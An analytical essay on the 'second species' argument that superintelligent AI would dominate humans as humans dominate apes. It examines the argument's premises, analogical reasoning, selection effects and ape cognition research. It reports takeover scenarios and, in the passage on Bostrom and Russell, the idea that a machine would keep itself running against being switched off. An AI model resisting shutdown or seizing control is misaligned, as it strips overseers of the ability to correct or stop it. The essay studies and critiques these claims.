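# What the gap between humans and other apes can tell us about superintelligence

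## The argument from humans and other apes

The second species argument is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, because it will have superior cognitive abilities. People who make this argument usually point to the other great apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are among the closest living relatives of humans and are physically stronger, yet their survival in the wild now depends largely on what humans decide about forests, hunting and conservation. Proponents expect humans to end up in a similar position once machines become much more intelligent than they are.

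The comparison appears in many introductions to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some writers build an argument on it, with premises and a conclusion, while others use it only to convey the worry quickly.

### The premises

A convenient step-by-step statement is AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. In substance it runs:

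1. Humans dominate other animal species, and have driven some of them extinct, primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans will therefore lose control of the future, which will then lose most of its value.
3. AI will take the place of humans as the "species" with the most superior cognitive abilities.

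The first premise is that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. A reader can accept that humans tend to get the land but doubt that this is why. One counterargument AI Impacts lists is that human dominance may come more from communication, and from information stored in culture and artifacts, than from the abilities of individual humans.

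The second premise applies the explanation to a new case and adds the value judgment that the future would be worse, not just controlled by a different species. A difference in ability alone cannot support that judgment, because the outcome would also depend on what the new species wanted. The third premise is a forecast about technology. It uses "species" loosely, since an AI system does not need to be alive or reproduce for the argument to apply to it, but it does need to act in the world in pursuit of some goals.

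*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), on the AI Impacts blog, includes another version of the argument. Its first premise attributes human dominance to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities", while the wiki page mentions only cognitive abilities. Its conclusion is also narrower, stating that AI will dominate humans but making no claim about the value of the future.

The mention of coordination adds to what a defender of the argument has to show. On the wiki's wording, AI systems would only have to out-think humans. On the blog's wording, they would also have to coordinate better than humans do, whether with copies of themselves, other AI systems or human helpers, and high scores on reasoning tests would be weak evidence that they could. Chimpanzees face a species that organises itself far better than they do, but a new AI system would face governments, armies and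 companies that already coordinate millions of people. If coordination explains much of humans' advantage over other apes, an AI system would need to match those organisations or gain the use of them. Copies of a single AI model might turn out to be very good at this, but a defender would still have to show that they are.

Some writers take a middle position, that coordination is itself a product of intelligence. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, writes that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and so control the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, begins earlier, with some relatively minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain that produced a great leap in cognitive ability. The leap let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information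 over generations, and productive technology, agriculture and dense populations followed. If that order is right, the shorter wording does little harm, because a more intelligent species could be expected to acquire better coordination along the way. Other writers emphasise the group from the start. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, credits human dominance to intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence".

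### Superintelligence, intelligence, institutions and control

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The argument needs this breadth because superiority in one narrow skill is not enough for dominance. As AI Impacts points out, a calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate anyone. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is a single mind or many minds working together.

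Individual intelligence is what one mind can learn, infer and plan without knowledge or help from others. The definition excludes both because most of what a modern adult can do depends on other people's discoveries. A gifted physicist who had grown up alone on an island would have the same individual intelligence but wouldn't know any physics.

An institution is a lasting set of shared rules and roles that lets people cooperate, such as a norm, market, firm or state. Control is the ability to decide an outcome despite another party's interests or resistance. Humans control a gorilla habitat because they can clear it or fence it off whatever the gorillas do. They can also use that control to protect the habitat, so we cannot predict from control alone how the weaker party will fare.

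Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls humans and machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. This definition puts intelligence close to control, since a party that reliably achieves its objectives is already getting its way. Russell accordingly writes that if a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, the machine gets what it wants. But the definition leaves uncertain whether an AI with strong cognitive skills would count as superintelligent. A system could excel at mathematics and programming and still fail to achieve its objectives because other parties held the money, the legal authority and the power supply. By Russell's definition, that system would be less intelligent than its test results suggest. Ngo instead describes AIs much more intelligent than humans as "much better than humans at using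 generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". His definition is easier to work with here because it separates understanding from power, so we can ask whether one brings the other.

### History and proponents

People had this worry long before it had a name. Russell quotes a passage from Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon* that mentions "the beasts of the field" alongside humans and warns that human bondage to machines will arrive noiselessly. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel. In a radio talk the same year, he added that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking,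 supplied another part of the later argument. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Bostrom's book brought the comparison with animals to a wide readership. Announcing the book, the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised its thesis that just as the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, human fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence. The announcement also noted that humans have an advantage the apes never had, since they get to make the first move. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that he sometimes compared the trajectories of people and gorillas, two primates of which one dominates the planet and the other is close to annihilation.

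Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, used the word "species" to make a somewhat different point. He wrote that if two different species both want to be the dominant one, and only one can be, "they are going to have conflict", and he proposed that humans merge with machines to avoid it. His argument depends little on superior intelligence, because the conflict comes from both species wanting the same position. AI Impacts dates the passage to 2015, but it comes from his 2017 blog post "The Merge", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* records.

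Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of *Human Compatible*, he says that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Most of Russell's book is about how they can. He rejects the simplest answer, ending AI research, as both undesirable and very hard to enforce. Popular retellings tend to leave out steps in the causal story. For example, the economist Edoardo Campanella wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination".

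Ngo named the second species argument and tried to replace its intuitions with explicit claims. The version he defends in *AGI safety from first principles* has four: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned, meaning aimed at outcomes humans do not want; and they would gain control of humanity's future. Two of these claims concern goals, which the comparison with apes alone does not address. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks his confidence in the claims, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He adds that human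 success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence, which is a substantial concession because an AI could have the intelligence without the drive.

Joe Carlsmith opened a series of essays with the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). His version has one premise, that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but finds it useful as an intuition pump, a thought experiment that brings out a judgement without proving it. He often uses something like it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, for example by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He concedes that a similar comparison with arriving aliens is also inconclusive, because with AI "we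 get to build the aliens in question".

"Humanity's Special Power", the first chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get. The language of species reappeared in the press in July 2026, when a critical article in The Nation (2026) cited an old post by Altman. The post called humans "the first species ever to design our own descendants" and contrasted a successful merge with a future in which humanity serves as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades away. The magazine cited the passage as evidence of what Altman expects to happen to people, without endorsing his argument.

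### Three predictions from one comparison

Writers compare humans with other apes to predict who will end up in control, how large and sudden the gap in ability will be, and whether humans could understand what a superintelligent AI is doing. These predictions often appear together. For example, Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, contains versions of at least two within a few minutes.

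Bostrom observes that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit human male, pound for pound, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on the chimpanzees. He doubts that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to stop humans, he says, but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be better at this than humans are. Russell has similar doubts about the off-switch, but his argument does not rely on the comparison with apes. A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody turns it off first, so almost any objective gives a sufficiently intelligent machine a reason to keep itself running.

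The prediction about the size of the gap starts with Bostrom's comparison of Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 lexical symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Bostrom says their brains are basically the same, except that Witten's is a little larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring. Those tricks cannot be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. Minor changes therefore took our lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and further changes to the machinery of thought could have equally large consequences.

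Bostrom also expects AI to pass through the human range suddenly. He thinks it will take many years of work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but that AI will pass Witten almost immediately afterward. In *Superintelligence* he compares progress to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. Part of his case is about hardware and doesn't depend on the comparison with apes. In the talk he notes that neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second while transistors run at gigahertz speeds, and that a computer can be as big as a warehouse. In the expert surveys he reports, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty years. Bostrom says he puts a higher probability than those experts did on a relatively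 quick transition.

The prediction about understanding is usually the least explicit. A gorilla cannot follow the reasoning behind a logging concession, and a human might be equally unable to follow a superintelligence's plans. Russell claims, more cautiously, that it is very hard and perhaps impossible for humans to anticipate every disastrous way such a machine could choose to achieve its objective. People who fail to foresee a plan may still understand it once somebody explains it, but the ape comparison, taken literally, suggests that they would not understand it even then. Carlsmith expects the difficulty to be mostly on the human side, with sufficiently superintelligent AIs knowing people better than people know themselves.

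Any one of these predictions could come true without the others. AI systems might overtake humans slowly, in steps that everyone could follow, and still end up in control. Humans can also fail to understand what an AI system does without losing control to it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its most famous move, as Campanella recounts in the Taipei Times, looked like a mistake until it proved highly effective. No human player would have devised the move, but playing it gave the program no power over anyone.

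## When an analogy counts as evidence

All three predictions are inferences from something known about humans and other apes to something similar about AI and humans. Philosophers call this an analogical argument. They call the known case, here humans and other apes, the source, and the unknown case, here AI and humans, the target. Humans are the stronger party in the source but the weaker party in the target.

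Analogical arguments vary widely in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes. This works because the two problems have similar equations. The philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785, when he suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones, but philosophers of science have proposed several tests.

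### Likenesses and differences

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses between source and target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart, and the prediction always comes from this group. The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in the 1960s, set out the features in two columns, one for each case. For the apes, her columns might look like this:

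| Feature | Humans and other apes | AI and humans | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Humans have more than other apes | The AI has more than humans, by assumption | Positive |
| Shared resources | Both can use the same land | Both can use the same land, energy and materials | Positive |
| Origin of the stronger party | Apes did not design humans | Humans design and train AI | Negative |
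| Organisation of the weaker party | Apes have no laws, states or armies | Humans have all of these | Negative |
| Supplies | Humans never relied on apes for food | AI relies on people for chips and electricity, at least at first | Negative |
| Coordination | Humans coordinate far better than apes | Unknown | Neutral |
| Goals | Humans often want things that harm apes | Unknown | Neutral |
| Control | Humans largely decide what happens to apes | The prediction | Neutral |

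The fact that computers are not animals does not by itself undermine the analogy. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The relation between the stronger and weaker party has to match in both cases.

Counting similarities and differences is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because the count depends on how we divide up the properties. If we split "organisation" into laws, states and armies, one difference becomes three and the argument looks weaker, although nothing about the world has changed. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill relied on this kind of count when he thought that two things that agreed in nine known properties out of ten had a 90% chance of agreeing in another.

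Some similarities are irrelevant to an analogy's conclusion, and others count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which one scientist cited as a reason to think simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but it was probably more hospitable then because cold makes life harder. Early humans' large brains, similarly, used a lot of energy. An AI that used huge amounts of electricity would resemble early humans in this respect, but needing so much power would make it easier to stop.

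Hesse therefore cared about the relations within each column as well as those between columns. She required that the shared features be causally related to the predicted one in the source, and that the target not lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid, but the comparison failed her second requirement once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

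Both requirements can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with "electrical fluid", and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but his prediction was reasonable. He could also test it, and he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Testing whether a superintelligence would take control could be catastrophic if it did.

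### Why the source turned out as it did

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a model in 2010 that starts with the explanation of the source and only then compares it with the target. The model requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature the argument predicts. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

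Geometry offers a simple example of Bartha's method. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess the guess, we would write out the proof for rectangles and check whether any step uses something that has no counterpart in three dimensions, ignoring any resemblance between rectangles and boxes that the proof doesn't use.

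In the ape analogy, the counterpart of the proof is an explanation of how humans came to control other apes. If humans did so through individual intelligence, because each of them could out-plan any ape, then the relevant similarity is cognitive ability, and it is already a premise of the argument that the AI has more of it. But if humans gained control by pooling knowledge and organising in large groups, the relevant similarity is coordination, which is neutral, so the argument still lacks the similarity it needs.

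Which differences matter also depends on why apes lost control to humans. If apes lost because they could not organise any resistance, it is critical that humans have governments and armies. This difference matters less if apes lost because humans could anticipate whatever they did, since a much better planner might find ways to work through governments and armies, or around them. Defenders and critics of the argument therefore both have to explain how humans gained control before they can say whether a difference matters.

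John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further and denies that any general principle of analogy exists. In his view, each good analogical inference works because of particular facts about the systems involved. Galileo saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and he concluded that the Moon had mountains. The inference succeeded because light and shadow behave the same way on the Moon as on Earth, where the rising sun strikes mountaintops first. Norton calls a regularity that covers both cases "the fact of analogy".

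In the ape case, the regularity might be that an agent much better at planning than its rivals comes to control the resources they need. If researchers could establish this from many cases, they could apply it to AI directly, and the apes would be one instance of it. The ape case alone cannot establish the regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's theory is little help when the underlying regularity is unclear, as it is here. But his theory does suggest investigating how often greater ability leads to control, and under what conditions.

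### Illustration, possibility and probability

How strict these tests should be depends on the analogy's purpose. Carlsmith's two-sentence version is mostly an illustration. An illustration can succeed even if the two cases have different causes, as long as the audience does not mistake it for a proof.

An analogy can also show that something is possible. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, pointed out that birds, bats and insects had demonstrated heavier-than-air flight long before people managed it. Similarly, the history of humans and other apes shows that a physically stronger species can become dependent on the decisions of a close relative. Neither strength nor having existed first is enough to keep a species safe. This history is weaker evidence that a machine could take control from the people who built it, because apes didn't build humans.

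Philosophers often want a little more than possibility, and call a hypothesis plausible when there is enough initial reason to investigate it. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley learned that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density has no gravity inside it. He suggested that electrical forces might follow the same inverse-square law as gravity. His analogy gave a reason to test that law out of the many that were consistent with what people then knew. Bartha's requirements aim at plausibility. They rule out analogies with a *known* critical difference, and people who know very little about the target will not know of many such differences.

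An analogy has to meet the highest standard when it is used as evidence of how likely a conclusion is. The second species argument involves a claim about likelihood, because its conclusion is that humans *will* lose control. A reader can agree that the comparison with apes shows this danger is worth studying and still think it unlikely.

### One main case and many rivals

A single case can sometimes justify a general conclusion. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that one careful experiment can be enough if the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. Human evolution was nothing like a controlled experiment. Brains, language, tools and social life all changed in the same lineage, so it is hard to tell which of them gave humans control over other species. Counting gorillas, wolves, elephants and thousands of other species as separate cases would tell us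 much more about humans than about what intelligence does in general, because humans are the stronger party in every case.

Writers also chose the ape case because it fits their argument. The economist Roy Harrod tried to justify analogies statistically by treating the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the sample isn't random, because people who present an analogy are always partisan, with advocates stressing the similarities and critics the differences. The same bias can affect the choice of source. Someone who already fears an AI takeover will think of gorillas more readily than of cases where the more capable party looked after the weaker one.

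Statisticians call a related difficulty the reference class problem. To estimate the probability of an event from past cases, we have to decide which past cases it belongs with, and different choices give different answers. A superintelligence would belong to several classes at once:

- **Children and parents.** Children often become more capable than their ageing parents and usually do not turn on them. Parents also have years in which to influence what their children value. But children inherit human instincts, and AI systems do not.
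- **Firms.** A large company can do far more than any individual, yet laws, customers and employees restrain it. A company consists of people, however, and cannot act without them.
- **Conquest.** Some small groups of invaders have overpowered much larger societies. Both sides were human, so this comparison suggests that control can change hands without any large difference in individual intelligence.
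- **New technologies.** Electricity transformed the world without taking control of it. But electricity has no goals, and the second species argument concerns machines that do.

Bartha's requirements are more useful here than averaging the answers, because we can ask what caused the outcome in each comparison and whether the same cause would operate with AI. To average the answers, we would need to decide how much weight each comparison deserves, and we have no rule for that.

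The choice of analogy also has practical consequences. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI and recorded what each one encourages policymakers to emphasise. Policymakers who think of AI as an animal may ask how to protect it from abuse and who is liable for its actions. Those who call it humanity's "mind children" may ask what duties its creators have towards it, and those who compare it to electricity are more likely to discuss industry and inequality. The list also includes AI as an evolutionary successor, which is close to the second species argument and directs attention to the long-run future of humanity.

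Maas gives examples from law where the choice of comparison partly determined the answer. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. In the United States, a chatbot might have some protection from liability for what it writes if a court treats it as a search engine, but none if the court treats it as an author. The Rockefeller Foundation describes a similar dispute in 1965, when the Johnson administration's debate over Vietnam came down to whether the situation was more like Munich or Korea.

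The effect of a metaphor can be modest, though. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. Most people in both groups still chose law enforcement. Maas does not want people to give up analogies, and he thinks a metaphor can be more or less suitable for a purpose but not simply wrong. He mainly warns that settling on one comparison hides the others.

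### Observer selection

Even if everybody chose their comparisons impartially, another bias would remain, because people can only observe a history that produced people. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) studies how this affects the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did.

They contrast two scenarios. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, this takes so much luck that only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces it. In either scenario, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. So we can't obviously infer from our existence whether intelligence was easy to evolve.

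How far this undermines the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everybody would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, and equally likely afterwards.

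The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because more planets would then have observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. Octopuses and crows evolved complex learning, memory and tool use on branches separate from ours, and the last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that these abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

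We have no similar evidence for the last stage, from ape-like to human intelligence, because only one surviving lineage has completed it. The stage may be hard, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following, as humans did by taking over the role of dominant tool-user. Most civilisations would then find no equally intelligent species living alongside them, even if such intelligence evolved easily. The wide gap between living humans and living apes is therefore weak evidence about how difficult it was to cross.

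The speed at which evolution crossed the gap is also hard to interpret. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years to pick will have taken them a fraction of an hour, so a short time does not prove that a lock was easy. But the same model does limit how many very improbable steps could fit into a short period. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This partly supports Bostrom's view that only a few minor changes separate a bonobo from a physicist, but one of those changes could still have been extremely improbable. Shulman's slides on the subject list a hard step up from the level of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses as a remaining possibility.

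The paper concludes that selection effects do not seriously weaken the evolutionary argument about how hard intelligence is to produce. Similar reasoning can apply to whether intelligence leads to control. Even if intelligent species usually stayed rare or died out, and only occasionally took over their planets, most individuals able to wonder about this would live on planets their species had taken over, because those planets would have by far the largest populations. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should then expect to find ourselves in a dominant species even if intelligence seldom leads to dominance.

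### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how these doubts affect a probability. It multiplies the odds someone gives a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that before considering the apes, a reader gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that an AI much more intelligent than humans would gain control of humanity's future. The evidence is that humans, who are more intelligent than other apes, gained control over them. Suppose also that this evidence is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, because human control over apes and AI control over humans may both reflect a general tendency for intelligence to bring control. The odds then become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

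Now suppose the likeness in intelligence has only a 50% chance of being causally relevant, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the evidence has a probability of 20% whether or not the likeness is relevant. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence has a probability of 60% when the likeness is relevant and 20% when it is not, so an irrelevant likeness has a ratio of 1. The 60% and 20% average to 40%, which makes the overall ratio 40% to 20%, or 2. The odds become 2 to 4, and the probability is about 33%.

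Averaging 3 and 1 gives the right answer only because we assumed that, if the hypothesis is false, the evidence is equally probable whether or not the likeness is relevant. We could instead assume the evidence has a 60% probability whenever the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of the evidence would be 20% with a relevant likeness and 60% with an irrelevant one, which averages 40%. The ratio would then be 1.5 and the final probability about 27%, even though the likeness still has a 50% chance of being relevant.

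A rival comparison can cancel the update. If the reader treats the comparison with parents and children as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, the probability falls from 33% back to 20%. In practice the comparisons overlap, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would exaggerate their combined effect.

The largest practical difficulty is that nearly everybody who considers the risk from AI already knows what happened to gorillas. A reader whose 20% reflects that knowledge would count it twice by multiplying again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways around this. Some philosophers use an analogy only to decide whether a new hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. Others let people revise that probability after thinking harder about facts they already knew, without a fixed rule for how much. A more recent and disputed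 proposal is to get new evidence by experimenting on a stand-in for the target, as physicists do with laboratory analogues of black holes.

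## What separates human minds from ape minds

The table of likenesses and differences lists cognitive ability as a likeness because humans have more of it than other apes, just as a superintelligence would have more than humans. The difference between humans and other apes is obvious in adults, but an adult who can read, do long division and use a map has had decades of help from other people, which doesn't count as individual intelligence. To set that help aside, psychologists usually compare apes with young children, who have had much less of it, on problems that are new to both.

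### One set of tests for apes and children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known comparison, in which 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half took the same tests. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. The researchers compared two explanations of human cleverness. Under the general intelligence hypothesis, large brains make people better at everything, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Under the researchers' own cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, so young children should be well ahead on social tasks but only match apes on physical ones.

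Each participant spent three to five hours on sixteen tasks, spread over several days. The ten tasks about the physical world included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, using a noise to locate food, and pulling in food with a stick. The six social tasks included following a person's gaze and working out what somebody had tried and failed to do. The table gives the average share of correct responses. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean understanding what others see, want and know.

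| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the averages hide large differences between tasks. On the stick task, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of the children. The children did better on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before touching anything, such as working out from a noise where the food was (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues concede that their results could also mean that humans are better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts.

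The size of the social gap also depends heavily on social learning, which the researchers measured with only three trials. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one in which food was stuck inside a tube. Apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while children copied the method the experimenter had just shown them. The three trials make up a third of the social average. Without them, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

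Guessing may also have distorted the comparison by hiding some of the difference in physical skills. Participants could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and lucky guesses raise the scores of weak performers most.

Critics can also object that humans ran all the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies using the same social tasks, replacing the human with a member of the ape's own species had no significant effect. They also measured how readily participants approached new people and objects, and found that the apes were bolder than the children. This is a fair answer to the worry that the apes were frightened, but a weaker one to the worry that an ape has less reason than a child to copy a human.

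The apes were captive, but they had grown up in close contact with people, in surroundings the researchers considered among the richest available to captive apes. This background could have biased the results in either direction. Contact with humans probably helped them read human gestures, but they had less opportunity than wild apes to learn the skills of their own species.

Age complicates the comparison further. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers who would soon be far ahead of them. Their tie on the physical tasks therefore does not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason about objects equally well. The researchers chose children this young because they had not yet learned to read or gone to school. But the children had been using language for about a year, so the study cannot separate the abilities the children were born with from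 those they gained through conversation.

Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four parrot species, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Some of the results make the original ones harder to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys performed about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. Perhaps these skills are common among clever animals, or perhaps the tasks are too coarse to detect differences that matter. Either way, similar scores on this battery are weak evidence that two species have similar minds.

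### Ayumu and the numbers

Apes sometimes appear to beat adult humans at mental tasks. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, remembered numerals better than university students. They had taught six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the numerals' order. There are 120 possible orders, so guessing would almost never work. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, is too brief for the eyes to explore the screen.

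Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine students took the test. The students and Ai got worse as the display time became shorter, while Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. He did clearly better than the students at the two shorter durations. Inoue and Matsuzawa likened his ability to eidetic imagery, which lets some children retain a detailed picture of a complex scene.

However, Ayumu had been working on numeral tasks since he was four and took ten sessions of the final test, while each student took one. Collins had accepted the claim about Ayumu's memory in one blog post, but he corrected it in another, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, where he describes an experiment published in 2009 in which trained people matched Ayumu. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, then trained two university students who substantially outperformed him. Two students are very few, but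 they are enough to refute the original claim that Ayumu's memory was beyond human reach.

It is still unclear how much chimpanzees can hold in working memory, which keeps information available during a task. Collins cites a 2022 review by Read and colleagues that put the limit at two items, give or take one. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees searched boxes and had to avoid those they had already chosen. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. The tasks are different enough that both estimates could be right.

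*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, a 2024 review by Cantlon and Piantadosi, reports more typical results. After a year of practice on a number task like Ayumu's, chimpanzees generally performed within the human range with five numerals, but with six they got 65% right and humans got 80%. In a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, chimpanzees struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people managed twelve.

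### Brains and neurons

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. Neuroscientists estimate that humans also have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, about 86 billion compared with 28 billion. Nobody has a formula that converts neurons into ability, so this ratio doesn't show that humans are three times as intelligent. Having three times as many neurons might help modestly with some tasks and make others possible.

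The total number of neurons in a brain doesn't determine intelligence. An African elephant has around 257 billion, three times as many as a human, yet humans decide what happens to elephants. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception, memory and planning, has fewer than 6 billion neurons, while the human cortex has about 16 billion.

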